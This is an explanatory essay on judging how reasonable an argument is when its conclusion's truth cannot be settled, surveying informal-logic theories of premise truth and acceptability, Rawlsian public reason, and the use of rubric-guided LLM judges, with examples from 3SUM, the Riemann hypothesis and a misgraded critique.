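# Judging whether an argument is reasonable when its truth cannot be settled

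## What is being judged when an argument is judged?

Evaluating an argument means assessing the reasons someone gives for a claim. Teachers do this when they mark essays, courts when they weigh submissions, and editors when they decide what to print. Since about 2023, people have also used large language models (LLMs) for this, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text and can then follow written instructions. Evaluators can check some claims against a known answer. In ethics, policy and philosophy there is often no such answer, and one proposal for these cases is to grade how reasonable the argument is and leave aside whether its conclusion is true. Such a grade may reward smooth writing or agreement with the grader instead of good reasons, depending largely on what exactly the evaluator sets out to score.

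### Premises, conclusions and the link between them

Logicians use "argument" to mean a conclusion together with the premises that someone offers as reasons for it. The philosopher David Hitchcock, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, adds a third part, the inference from the premises to the conclusion.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The argument is valid because the conclusion must be true if both premises are, and doubts about Aunt Dahlia's judgment don't change that. A sound argument is valid and also has true premises. This one is unsound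 because Aunt Dahlia is fallible, which makes the second premise false. The conclusion could still be true, since Bertie may have a duty to marry Madeline for some reason unrelated to his aunt.

Few arguments outside logic textbooks are valid in this strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the *Houston Chronicle*, which argues that small businesses are important because they give entrepreneurs opportunities and create more satisfying jobs than large companies do. A reader could accept both reasons and still doubt the conclusion, so the reasons support it only to a degree. Informal logic, the field that studies such everyday arguments, may also require only that a premise be acceptable, meaning that the audience has good grounds to accept it, whether or not it is true. Judging whether an argument is reasonable then means judging how well acceptable reasons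 support its conclusion and how well it meets objections.

### Four things a score could track

An evaluator might judge the small-business argument only by whether its conclusion is true. This requires knowledge of the economy, and the evaluator can ignore the article's reasoning. A correct claim earns full marks even if the reasons for it are weak.

Another evaluator might assume the premises are true and ask how strongly they support the conclusion. The argument then looks weak, because it compares how satisfying jobs are at small and large firms but not how many people the firms employ or what they pay, and a firm's importance could easily depend on either.

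Coherence is how well a set of claims fits together. It ranges from bare consistency, where no claim contradicts another, to mutual support, where each claim makes the others easier to believe. The same article would have been less coherent if it had complained two paragraphs later that small firms make their staff miserable. A text can be perfectly coherent and entirely false, as a well-plotted detective novel is.

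Persuasiveness is how much an argument changes its audience's views, whatever its merits. One could measure it by polling readers before and after they read the argument, and a vivid story about a baker might change their views more than any statistic. Fluency, meaning the ease, polish and confidence of the writing, may also persuade readers without adding anything to the reasons.

Since antiquity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logic has treated an argument as an attempt to justify a conclusion, rhetoric as an attempt to persuade, and dialectic as a move in an exchange between opponents. Informal logicians care mainly about justification, but many have adopted dialectic's requirement that an arguer answer reasonable objections.

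### A good argument for a false conclusion

The support for a claim can be completely at odds with whether the claim is true, as a clear case from computer science showed in October 2026. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the length of the shortest route between every pair of points in a network.

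The textbook method for 3SUM takes time proportional to *n*² on a list of *n* numbers, so doubling the list quadruples the work. The textbook method for APSP takes time proportional to *n*³ on a network of *n* points. Researchers built a good part of the theory of how hard such problems are on two hypotheses, that no algorithm could lower either exponent by any fixed amount, however small.

Around 2024, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote down his reasons for believing these conjectures. He published the note as a curiosity in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Lance Fortnow. His first reason was that many people had worked on 3SUM without beating the quadratic method, which he called "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". He labelled his last reason as just his opinion.

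The first reason was stronger than its modest wording suggests. Decades of work had sped up 3SUM only by factors so slight that the exponent stayed at 2. Researchers had also linked 3SUM to a group of other problems (Gasarch counted 15 to 20), proving that a real improvement on any of them would give one on all, including 3SUM. Everyone who had failed to improve one of those problems had therefore, in effect, failed at 3SUM too. Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, in *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses*, used "even more believable" to describe versions of the hypotheses for arbitrary real numbers. In February 2026, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, were still treating the 3SUM hypothesis as a "long-standing barrier" to work around.

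Eight months later the hypotheses were refuted, including the real-number versions. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, solve 3SUM in time *n*^1.9992 and APSP in time *n*^2.9995. On a list of a billion numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent alone would reduce the work by less than 2 percent, and the algorithm has so much fixed overhead that nobody would run it in its present form. But the hypotheses ruled out any fixed reduction in the exponent, however small. Claude, Anthropic's language model, found the core algorithm during a session on open problems in cryptography. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it, and Claude then verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Within days, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for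 3SUM and APSP*, gave a shorter proof with slightly weaker exponents.

The old argument relied on a failed search, which is evidence that there is nothing to find only to the extent that people searched in the right places. The new algorithm adapts a method for multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, and saves time by skipping calculations whose results aren't needed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried the same general approach with other algebraic identities, without success. Their failure was good evidence for a conclusion that turned out to be false.

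There was also reason for doubt beforehand, because researchers already knew that 3SUM has very fast solutions in certain idealised models of computation, and they knew of no such solutions for several other supposedly hard problems. A careful grader in 2024 would probably have marked the argument strong but not conclusive, and that still seems the right mark given the evidence available then. Anyone who made the same argument today would deserve a much lower mark for ignoring a known counterexample.

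The episode also shows that hypotheses that fit together well can all be wrong. These hypotheses were linked by proofs that one problem is at least as hard as another, and each such proof also shows how to solve the second problem with any fast method for the first. When researchers found a fast method for one problem, the proofs extended it to others, which refuted a whole family of hardness claims.

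### A bad argument for a true conclusion

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is the opposite case. In 2018 the eminent mathematician Michael Atiyah told an audience in Heidelberg that he had proved it, in a proof a few lines long. The American Mathematical Society's *On Michael Atiyah and the Riemann Hypothesis* (2018) covered the announcement and the doubts it raised. The Aperiodical (2018), a mathematics news site, remarked that Atiyah had evidently not consulted anyone before presenting the proof. Mathematicians did not accept it.

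The conclusion was nevertheless true. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis together with Claude. Kai Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm that every step was valid. Their 2026 proof does not make the argument in Atiyah's lecture any better. The Aperiodical mentioned that claimed proofs of the hypothesis regularly end up in mathematicians' wastepaper bins, and those attempts also had a true conclusion.

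With one conclusion to a column, the cases fill all four combinations of quality and truth:

| | Conclusion true: the Riemann hypothesis | Conclusion false: no algorithm for 3SUM improves on the exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Good argument** | Alpöge's computer-checked proof of 2026 | Decades of expert search found nothing much faster |
| **Bad argument** | Atiyah's proof of 2018 | "I think so", offered as the only reason |

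An evaluator who scores truth gives both arguments in a column the same mark, while one who scores support ranks the top row above the bottom row and could have done so before anyone knew the answer to either question.

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often good arguments end in false conclusions. Gasarch counted himself right on one of his four favourite hardness assumptions, since OpenAI refuted another of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in the same month. But he was writing because the month had been so bad, so his record may not be typical.

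### Questions without an answer key

Both stories ended with an answer. For other questions, the ground truth (the known correct answer used to check a judgment) may come late or never, and the reasons vary.

Some questions, such as forecasts and open problems in mathematics, will probably be settled in time. Nobody knows, for example, whether a computer can check *n* points for three on a common line in substantially less than *n*² time. Until October 2026, the supposed hardness of 3SUM was a standard reason to think it couldn't. That reason no longer holds, so what it is reasonable to believe has changed, even though the true answer is the same and still unknown.

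Other questions are empirical and have an answer, but nobody can find it. No one can rerun 1914 to see whether the First World War would have broken out without the assassination in Sarajevo, but historians can still argue about it well or badly.

Questions of value depend only partly on facts. Two people could agree on all the facts about the women and children involved in gestational surrogacy and still disagree about whether a country should legalise it, because they weigh autonomy and the risk of exploitation differently.

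Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if we have no realistically accessible ground truth for it and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Questions about free will, consciousness and most of ethics qualify, so the class overlaps with questions of value. Whether a chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question. They also listed the Riemann hypothesis as a non-example in September 2025, when it was still unproved. They were right to do so, because mathematicians agreed on what would count as an answer, whereas philosophers have no such agreement about free will. Many subjects include both conceptual and non-conceptual questions. In voting theory, for example, we can prove whether a set of axioms is consistent, but whether the axioms capture what we mean by "fair" is a conceptual question.

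A question is contested, in the strict sense, if informed people disagree about it and no accepted method can currently answer it. Before it was refuted, the 3SUM hypothesis met only the second condition, since most experts agreed about it. Conceptual questions usually meet both. Cooper and colleagues think that arguments about conceptual questions are easier to evaluate than conclusions, an idea that motivated their collection of expert-rated arguments.

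### LLM judges and rubrics

An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to score or compare texts. LLM judges are used mainly because human evaluation is expensive and hard to scale, as the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The instructions often include a rubric, a written list of criteria with a description of each score level. Teachers have long used rubrics to keep their marking consistent, and LLM judges are given them for a similar reason. An LLM judge's verdict can change with the order and length of the texts, or from one run to the next. *CDRRM* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, recommends explicit criteria to make the verdict more stable.

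Most of these judges grade the output of other language models. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) reports that single judges are now common in public leaderboards and internal evaluations. *LAMUS* (2026), a paper on legal arguments, lists other applications, including education, legal reasoning and content moderation. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) sorted 49 studies by how they used the judge. Thirty-seven used it only to score or compare outputs, nine used it to give feedback to the agents in a multi-agent system, and three used its scores to train another model. Mistakes matter most in training, because the new model learns to produce whatever the judge over-rewards.

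One example of a mistake involves the Aunt Dahlia argument, which Cooper and colleagues present as an attempt to derive an "ought" from purely factual premises. Two of the critiques they collected have the same conclusion, in nearly the same words, that the argument fails to get from "is" to "ought". One critique's objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what somebody believes. Three human raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall, while Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model working from a rubric, gave it 0.9 and praised its precision and clarity. The other critique places the hidden "ought" in the second premise, which is correct because if everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same three people gave that critique between 0.95 and 1.

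## Must the premises be true, or only acceptable?

The argument about Aunt Dahlia relies on the premise that everything she believes is true. This premise is false, and nobody has good grounds to accept it. Theorists disagree about which of these faults makes the argument bad. Anyone evaluating an argument on a contested question needs an answer, because people can often examine the grounds for a premise even when nobody can establish whether it is true.

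Twentieth-century logic textbooks usually taught that a good argument is a sound one. In his 1970 book *Fallacies*, the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin argued that soundness is the wrong standard for arguments between people.

### Hamblin's three families of criteria

Hamblin sorted the tests that people apply to arguments into three families. Alethic criteria (from the Greek word for truth) concern what is true, epistemic criteria concern what somebody knows, and dialectical criteria concern what the people arguing accept. Teaching notes on the book from McMaster University compare them roughly like this:

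| | Alethic | Epistemic | Dialectical |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premises** | True | Known to be true | Accepted |
| **Step to the conclusion** | Follows fairly directly | Follows clearly | Of an accepted kind |
| **Unstated premises** | Of a kind that arguers may omit | Taken for granted | Accepted as omissible |
| **Conclusion, without the argument** | No requirement | In doubt | Not accepted |

The bottom row rules out begging the question. If it does rain, "It will rain because it will rain" passes every alethic test, since the premise is true and the conclusion certainly follows, but it fails the epistemic test because nobody can know the premise while doubting the conclusion.

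Hamblin thought the alethic criteria were too weak, since a true premise is useless to people who don't know it. *The Truth about Orangutans* (Tindale, 2003) discusses Hamblin's best-known example, in which one ancient Roman tells another that oranges are good for orang-utans because they contain dietary supplements. The premise was already true, but no Roman had heard of vitamins, so it should not have persuaded the listener. Requiring premises to be known solves that problem but excludes too many good arguments, because people often argue well from shared premises that they don't strictly know, some of which turn out to be false. Hamblin therefore preferred the dialectical criteria for practical purposes.

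Hamblin also objected to the idea that anyone can certify a premise as true. He wrote that truth and validity are "onlookers' concepts" that presuppose a "God's-eye-view" of the dispute. Suppose Ann tells Ben it is true that the minister lied. Ben learns that Ann accepts this, and he would have learned as much if she had left out "it is true that". A bystander who says Ann is right only adds another opinion, and so does a logician, whom Hamblin called "at best, a trained advocate".

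This objection shows that evaluators' knowledge is limited, but not that truth is just agreement. Hamblin was right that evaluators have no privileged view of the facts, and a language model that marks arguments has none either. But *Truth and Argument Evaluation* (Bondy 2010) repeats the philosopher Ralph Johnson's reply that whether the minister lied depends on the minister, while whether Ann accepts that the minister lied depends on Ann, so she can accept it and be wrong.

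Acceptance is also a weak standard on its own, since gullible audiences accept bad premises. Most of Hamblin's successors have therefore asked what an audience has good grounds to accept, regardless of what it actually accepts. *Should We Assess the Basic Premises of an Argument for Truth* (Allen, 1997) quotes the Canadian philosopher Trudy Govier's remark that "acceptability is not acceptance".

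### Relevance, acceptability and sufficiency

Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, his colleague at the University of Windsor in Ontario, built an influential set of criteria around that idea in their 1977 textbook *Logical Self-Defense*. On their account, a good argument has premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient to support it. A premise is relevant if it gives the conclusion any support, and the premises are sufficient if together they give enough support to make the conclusion worth accepting.

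The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example short enough to test in full: the forecast for this afternoon is heavy rain, so you should take an umbrella to work.

Whether the premise is acceptable depends on the listener's evidence. If a reliable friend has just read the forecast aloud, the listener has good grounds to accept that the forecast indicates rain. The premise is about the forecast, so a dry afternoon wouldn't make it false. It is also plainly relevant, whereas "your umbrella was expensive" would not be. Whether it is sufficient depends on things the speaker left out. It gives someone who walks to work enough reason to take an umbrella, but not someone who drives from one underground car park to another, even though the premise is just as acceptable and still slightly relevant.

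Govier's version keeps acceptability and relevance but replaces sufficiency with "good grounds", which means much the same. Allen (2013), in *Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy*, sets out her detailed guidance on acceptability. A premise is acceptable if, for example, it is common knowledge, a separate good argument supports it, or it rests on suitable testimony or expert authority. The friend's report of the forecast would be acceptable as testimony because the source is reliable, the claim is plausible and the friend is describing something she has read. A premise is unacceptable if common knowledge refutes it, it contradicts another premise, it is too vague for anyone to say what would support it, or only people who already believed the conclusion would accept it. An arguer can also ask the audience to accept a premise provisionally, but then the conclusion is provisional too.

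Govier calls a premise acceptable if it would be reasonable for the person addressed to accept it, and she tells readers who are appraising an argument to treat themselves as that person. This is sensible advice for a student checking a newspaper column, but it is risky for anyone who marks arguments. A judge who follows it while marking opposing essays on abortion will find one side's premises much more acceptable than the other's, and will sincerely report that one essay has better reasons. Naming a different audience in the instructions, such as informed people who haven't made up their minds, reduces the problem, but the judge still has to guess what those people have grounds to accept.

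None of these criteria requires an argument to answer objections. In *Manifest Rationality* (2000), Johnson added what he called a dialectical tier, in which the arguer must address the standard objections, rival positions and the consequences of the view. The friend would do this by explaining why a raincoat won't be enough. Douglas Walton's critical questions serve a similar purpose for particular types of argument, and some essay scoring schemes mark relevance, acceptability and sufficiency separately.

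### Johnson's case for true premises

By the time he wrote that book, Johnson had changed his mind about the first criterion. In *The Problem Of Truth For Theories Of Argument*, Johnson (1998) argued that informal logicians, himself included, had been wrong to drop the requirement that premises be true. He wanted premises to be both true and acceptable.

He began with three familiar arguments for the requirement that premises be true. The requirement goes back to Aristotle, and it matches ordinary practice, since people constantly object to arguments by saying that a premise isn't true. And if argument is a way of reaching the truth, it is hard to see how false premises could lead there. The appeal to history is weak, because the critics claim that the tradition was wrong. Bondy has a good answer to the appeal to practice. "That's not true" is a fair objection only if the objector has some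 reason to think the premise false, and anyone who learns of that reason no longer has the same grounds to accept the premise. An evaluator who checks only acceptability can therefore uphold the same objection. The argument from the purpose of arguing is stronger, and most of the later debate is about it.

Johnson listed six arguments against requiring true premises, including Hamblin's argument about the God's-eye view. The most practical is that it is often very hard to find out what is true, especially in ethics and politics. Allen replies that the same difficulty arises for knowledge. Most philosophers hold that nobody can know a falsehood, even though truth can be hard to determine. They conclude that it is sometimes hard to tell who knows what. Similarly, it may sometimes be hard to tell whether an argument is good.

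That reply saves the definition, but it doesn't help an evaluator judge a premise whose truth is unknown. Allen himself considers an argument that rests on the existence of intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. An evaluator who requires truth can't say whether the premise passes, while one who requires acceptability can mark it down because nobody has adequate grounds for it at present. But Allen doubts that acceptability is usually easier to judge. To decide whether a premise is acceptable to Jill, an evaluator has to know what Jill has seen and already believes, which may be harder to discover than whether the premise is true.

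Another of the six is that a good argument can survive a false premise. Johnson imagines someone who opens a plea for the environment by saying that all major cities threw parties to welcome 1998, when Tokyo and Madrid hadn't. A sensible reader would overlook the mistake. The example shows that not every premise has to be true, though a defender of the truth requirement could answer that the reader has ignored the false sentence and judged the rest.

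The other three objections are more philosophical. The first is that philosophers disagree about what truth is, and a theory of argument would have to pick a side. The second is that ideologues have committed terrible acts in the name of truth. They have, but this has no bearing on whether an argument's premises must be true. The third comes from the philosopher Stephen Stich, who holds that beliefs should serve our purposes and needn't be true. But false beliefs hinder most purposes. Someone who wants to stay dry, for example, needs accurate beliefs about the weather.

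A seventh objection is that requiring moral premises to be true makes no sense if, as some philosophers think, moral claims are neither true nor false. Allen answers that we could still require the other premises to be true and apply a different test to the moral ones. He adds that textbooks usually define a premise as a statement that could be true or false, so the objector needs a different definition. An evaluator can avoid this dispute by asking whether a moral premise is reasonable to accept, which people on both sides can discuss.

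### Does dropping the truth requirement smuggle it back in?

Johnson proposed what he called Johnson's Conjecture instead of trying to settle the matter by counting arguments. The conjecture is that theorists who officially drop the requirement that premises be true still rely on truth. They may use it unofficially, use other terms that presuppose it, or need it to explain what their criteria are for. He tested the conjecture on four textbooks, including his own.

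The usual definitions of inconsistency, relevance and validity all refer to truth. Johnson and Blair called two premises inconsistent if they could not both be true, and they tested a premise's relevance by supposing it was true and asking what followed for the truth of the conclusion. Govier similarly calls a premise relevant if its truth would count in favour of the conclusion. Even the fallacy of popularity, which treats a claim as true because most people believe it, seems to make no sense unless truth differs from belief.

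These theorists do use the concept of truth, but applying their criteria doesn't necessarily require checking whether the premises are true. Consistency, relevance and validity are relations between claims, and an evaluator can establish them by supposing that a claim is true. "The forecast indicates rain all day" and "the forecast indicates sunshine all day" can't both be true of the same forecast, and a reader can see this without looking at the forecast. Mathematicians have proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then so is this", and others can check those proofs without knowing whether the hypothesis is true. McMaster University's *Ralph Johnson*, a set of notes on the 2000 book, includes the same observation about relevance, that one can define it in terms of truth and still count a false premise as relevant.

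Bondy shows that acceptability also covers the seemingly harder case of contradictory premises, where an evaluator who finds the contradiction learns that at least one premise is false. People who notice the contradiction can't reasonably accept both premises. If even careful people would miss it, they may reasonably accept both until someone points it out.

Johnson then reasoned that if theorists need truth to explain their criteria, truth is good enough to be one of the criteria. This doesn't follow, because a concept can explain the purpose of a test without being part of the test. The designers of a smoke alarm need the concept of fire to explain what the alarm is for and what counts as a false alarm, but the alarm responds to smoke. Bondy gives truth a similar role, holding that arguments aim to persuade people rationally that something is true. On this view, acceptability is the right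 test of a premise because what people have good grounds to accept is, as far as they can tell, what is most likely to be true.

Tindale goes further and doubts that truth adds anything. He suggests that when Johnson and others say "true" in these passages, they often mean little more than that a claim fits with our other reasonable beliefs, and "acceptable" would do. That seems too strong. The linked hypotheses about 3SUM fitted together well, and we need the word "true" to say what was wrong with them. Johnson's conjecture therefore supports a weaker conclusion than he drew. An evaluator can assess premises without certifying that they are true, but a standard of acceptability that regularly lets in falsehoods is a bad standard, and we need the concept of truth to explain why.

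Truth and acceptability are also closer in practice than the debate suggests. As Allen points out, someone who wants to show that she can reasonably accept a premise will normally give evidence that it is true. An evaluator who examines that evidence does most of what a fact-checker would do, leaving out only the final judgment of whether the premise is true.

### Two senses of "good argument"

Allen responds that "good argument" has two senses and that a theory should keep both. In the logical sense, which he takes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, an argument is good if its premises are all true and either guarantee the conclusion or strongly support it. In the epistemological sense, which he adapts from Richard Feldman, an argument is good *for a particular person*. The premises must be acceptable to her, they must in fact guarantee or strongly support the conclusion, and she must be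 justified in believing that they do.

Allen illustrates the difference with a murder trial. The prosecution tells the jury that White's fingerprints were on the weapon, that a hidden camera filmed White committing the murder, and that White confessed freely. All three claims are false, but the jury has strong reasons to believe them and no reason to doubt them. The argument is good for the jury, who would be right to be persuaded by it, but it isn't good in the logical sense. When the deception comes to light, people will say that the evidence proved nothing and that the jurors did nothing wrong, and Allen's distinction allows both statements to be correct.

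It also answers one of Govier's strongest points. She argued that if good arguments need true premises, then past scientists who reasoned carefully from beliefs we now reject never had a good argument, which seems absurd. Allen can reply that their arguments failed in the logical sense, but that the scientists were justified in thinking them good.

Allen's case for the logical sense rests on the claim that a false premise supports nothing. If White's fingerprints weren't on the weapon, the statement that they were can't count towards his guilt. Allen admits that he can defend this intuition only with examples. A critic of his earlier work thought that the premises of a valid argument support its conclusion in some sense even when they are false, so the disagreement may be partly about what "support" means. An evaluator who assumes the premises are true and asks how strongly they bear on the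 conclusion is using the critic's sense. It is legitimate to measure this, provided nobody treats the result as a reason to believe the conclusion.

In 1959 a Canadian court convicted Steven Truscott of murdering Lynne Harper. As Allen reconstructs it, the prosecution argued that if Harper died between seven and eight in the evening, then Truscott must have killed her, and that she did die between seven and eight. The argument is valid, and the jury had evidence for both premises. In 2007 the Ontario Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because fresh evidence about the time of death could reasonably have left the jury in doubt. The judges had to decide whether the premise about the time of death still met the standard of proof, which is a question about acceptability. They could answer it without establishing whether the premise was true.

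### Justified belief or fair discussion?

Allen's second sense belongs to the epistemological theory of argument, a family of views according to which arguments exist to give people justified beliefs. John Biro and Harvey Siegel hold that a good argument provides reasons for believing that its conclusion is true. Goldman, in his later work, holds that it transfers justification from the premises to the conclusion. Lumer (2026), in *The Epistemic/Epistemological Theory of Argument*, defends the family on the practical grounds that people need accurate beliefs to plan what they do, and that an argument helps by listing what they would have to check to see for themselves that the conclusion is true or probable.

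Lumer uses two tests. An argument has "argumentative validity", which requires much more than logical validity, if its premises are true, they guarantee the conclusion or make it acceptable, and the argument could in principle teach somebody something new. It has "situational adequacy" if the particular listener already knows the premises and can follow the steps. Allen's scheme makes a similar division between facts and audience, but Lumer applies the second test only to arguments that have passed the first, so an argument with a false premise gets no credit for having been convincing on the evidence.

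Members of the family disagree about whether premises must be true. Bondy holds that a premise only needs to be acceptable, though he also thinks that arguments aim at truth. Pinto (2013) in effect agrees in *Truth and the virtue of arguments*, where he says that a good argument has premises that are reasonable to embrace and makes its conclusion reasonable to embrace too. He prefers "reasonable" to "justified" because ordinary speakers and lawyers already use the word, while "justified" commits its user to a particular theory of justification. Lumer objects that "reasonable" is "very, very vague". Both points apply to anyone who asks judges to score reasonableness, since every judge will understand the word but may interpret it differently from the others.

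In pragma-dialectics, the theory developed by the Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, people argue to resolve a difference of opinion, and they argue reasonably when they follow the rules of a critical discussion. Among other things, they must let each other raise doubts, defend their claims when challenged, and not present a premise as agreed when it isn't. A fallacy is a breach of these rules, so a speaker who threatens an opponent into silence commits one even if everything the speaker said was true.

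Johnson thought this approach also relied implicitly on truth, partly because two of its rules contain the word "falsely". But the rule about agreed premises forbids falsely presenting a premise *as an accepted starting point*. To apply it, an evaluator has to find out whether the other side accepted the premise, and can usually check this in the record of the discussion. Johnson's better objection was that van Eemeren and Grootendorst never clearly explained how acceptance differs from truth or how it could serve the same purpose.

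In a related objection, Lumer argues that two people can follow every rule and still agree on a false belief that neither had good reason to hold, because the rules don't tie the agreed premises to evidence. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on the conclusion. A defender could answer that people also disagree about which premises are justified on a contested question, and that it is much easier to establish whether someone dodged a challenge. But two astrologers can follow every rule while discussing a horoscope, so keeping to the rules is poor evidence that the reasons are good, even if it is good evidence of fair conduct. The theory is also harder to apply to a single essay than to a debate, because the evaluator has to imagine the opponent and decide what that opponent would have conceded.

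### Two hard cases

The theories lead to different judgments when a premise is true but nobody has grounds to accept it, or when it is false but everybody does. Hamblin's orang-utans were meant to illustrate the first situation, but they are a poor example. Johnson objected that the Romans wouldn't have doubted the premise about supplements, because they couldn't have understood it. Tindale concedes this and adds that they had never heard of orang-utans either. The McMaster notes on Johnson suggest a better premise, that the sun does not revolve around the earth, put to an audience in the Middle Ages.

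Suppose somebody tells a thirteenth-century scholar that day and night occur either because the sun circles the earth or because the earth turns, that the sun does not circle the earth, and that the earth therefore turns. The scholar understands every word and accepts the first premise. The second premise is true, but we can stipulate that nobody alive at the time has good grounds to accept it. White's trial is an example of the opposite situation, in which everyone in court has good grounds to accept false evidence.

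| Standard | The turning earth: true premise, no grounds | White's trial: false premises, good grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hamblin's alethic criteria | Good | Bad |
| Hamblin's epistemic criteria | Bad: nobody knows the premise | Bad: nobody can know a falsehood |
| Hamblin's dialectical criteria | Bad, unless the scholar happens to accept the premise | Good, if the jury accepts the evidence |
| Relevance, acceptability and sufficiency | Bad | Good |
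| Johnson's *Manifest Rationality* | Bad until the arguer supports the premise | Bad |
| Allen | Good logically, bad for the scholar | Bad logically, good for the jury |
| Lumer | Valid in his sense, but inadequate for the scholar | Not valid in his sense |
| Pragma-dialectics | Bad until the arguer defends the premise | Good, if both sides accept the evidence and keep to the rules |

The argument about the earth fully satisfies only the alethic criteria, which a lucky guess would also satisfy. Lumer's verdict needs a qualification, because he counts an argument as valid only if at least one person could justifiably believe its premises without yet being justified in believing its conclusion. A modern schoolchild who has learned that the sun stays still but hasn't yet worked out why it gets dark would be such a person. If nobody could have grounds for the premise, the argument would fail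 Lumer's test too.

White's trial divides the theories more sharply, but the division is of little use to an evaluator in the courtroom, who can't distinguish the case from one in which the fingerprints, the film and the confession are genuine. Johnson's rule, as Tindale reports it, is that an evaluator who believes a premise is false has a compelling reason not to accept it. That is correct, but the premise is then unacceptable to the evaluator as well. A truth requirement changes the assessment only when the evaluator knows something that the audience doesn't.

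Requiring true premises and requiring only acceptable ones lead to different verdicts mostly in hindsight. Once the fraud is known, an evaluator who requires truth will say that the case against White was never good, while Tindale would say that it was acceptable on the evidence then and is unacceptable now. A judge who knows about the fraud can honestly give either answer, so the instructions have to specify which standard to use. For an acceptability score, they also have to specify whose grounds count and on what date. Without a date, a language model with information about the algorithm of October 2026 could mark a 2024 defence of the 3SUM hypothesis as a blunder.

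## Why would an evaluator set truth aside on purpose?

The reason for judging an argument's acceptability instead of its truth is often practical. Edward Chang's SocraSynth, a system in which language models debate each other, favours reasonableness largely because the truth so often can't be established. Some philosophers and judges go further and hold that evaluators should sometimes leave truth out of the assessment even when they are confident they know it.

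### Rawls and the burdens of judgment

The philosopher John Rawls asked how a state can justify its laws to citizens who will never agree about religion or morality. Catholic teaching may be true, but an atheist who has to obey a law based on it gets no reason she could accept. In *Political Liberalism* (2005, first published in 1993), Rawls therefore wants citizens to argue about basic political questions from public reasons, which are reasons that people can share regardless of their other beliefs, such as the equal freedom of citizens.

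The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places the idea of public reason between two more familiar standards, consent and truth. Under this standard, a law doesn't need everyone's actual agreement, but being right isn't enough to justify it. A common rationale is that coercing people for reasons they could not reasonably accept fails to respect them, because it treats them as mere means.

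The proposal assumes that careful reasoning won't bring everyone to the same view. Rawls called the obstacles the burdens of judgment, and Althorpe lists six of them in *Political Liberalism's Skeptical Problem and the Burden of Total Experience*. The dispute over legalising gestational surrogacy could involve all six. Studies of how surrogate mothers fare may be complex and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter can still weigh them differently. "Exploitation" is a vague concept. Someone who tried for years to have a child will probably read the evidence differently from someone who has had to take dangerous work for low pay. There are moral considerations on both sides, and no society has room for every value, so any law will sacrifice something worth having. Two honest, intelligent and well-informed people could therefore still disagree.

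In Rawls's own sense of the word, "reasonable" people offer others fair terms of cooperation, keep to those terms if others do, and accept what follows from the burdens of judgment. Siscoe and Schaefer, in *Incoherent but Reasonable*, stress that this is a practical standard, which people can meet even if their beliefs are false or incoherent. It can't be used to mark essays, because a reasonable citizen can offer a dreadful argument, and a brilliant argument for dictatorship would still be politically unreasonable.

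Rawls's reason for restraint is more useful to an evaluator, but it applies mainly to those who hold power over people who reasonably disagree. If a state examination board gave higher marks to essays that reached the right conclusion about abortion, it would be using public authority to reward a moral doctrine, even if the doctrine were true. A friend who reads the same essay has no such authority and can say the conclusion is wrong. Rawls limited public reason to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and did not apply it to discussion in civil society. A marker who cited Rawls as grounds for striking out every religious premise would be going well beyond his view.

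Another worry is that if my belief isn't good enough to justify a law to other people, it may not be good enough for me either. Rawls denied that citizens should become "hesitant and uncertain" about their own convictions, but Althorpe quotes Leif Wenar's objection that the burdens "would suggest the likelihood of error on both sides". Althorpe answers that some formative experiences can't be fully communicated to people who haven't had them, so a religious believer can recognise that an atheist has reasoned well and still have grounds for belief that the atheist lacks. This may well describe many real disagreements, although a stubborn person could defend almost any belief in the same way. It is also little help to an evaluator, who can mark only the reasons on the page.

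### Can anyone do without truth altogether?

Joseph Raz argued in "Facing Diversity" (1990) that Rawls could not avoid claims about truth, because recommending a theory of justice for a society means recommending it as true, valid or something similar. If Rawls recommends his theory because agreement on it would bring stability and unity, he is assuming that justice in that society really does depend on stability and unity.

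Estlund (1998), in *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, replies that Raz confuses truth with legitimacy. When a court mistakenly acquits a guilty man, the state is still obliged to treat him as if he were innocent, for example by letting him vote. Similarly, citizens might have a duty to comply with a false theory of justice if it were the only one that all reasonable citizens could accept.

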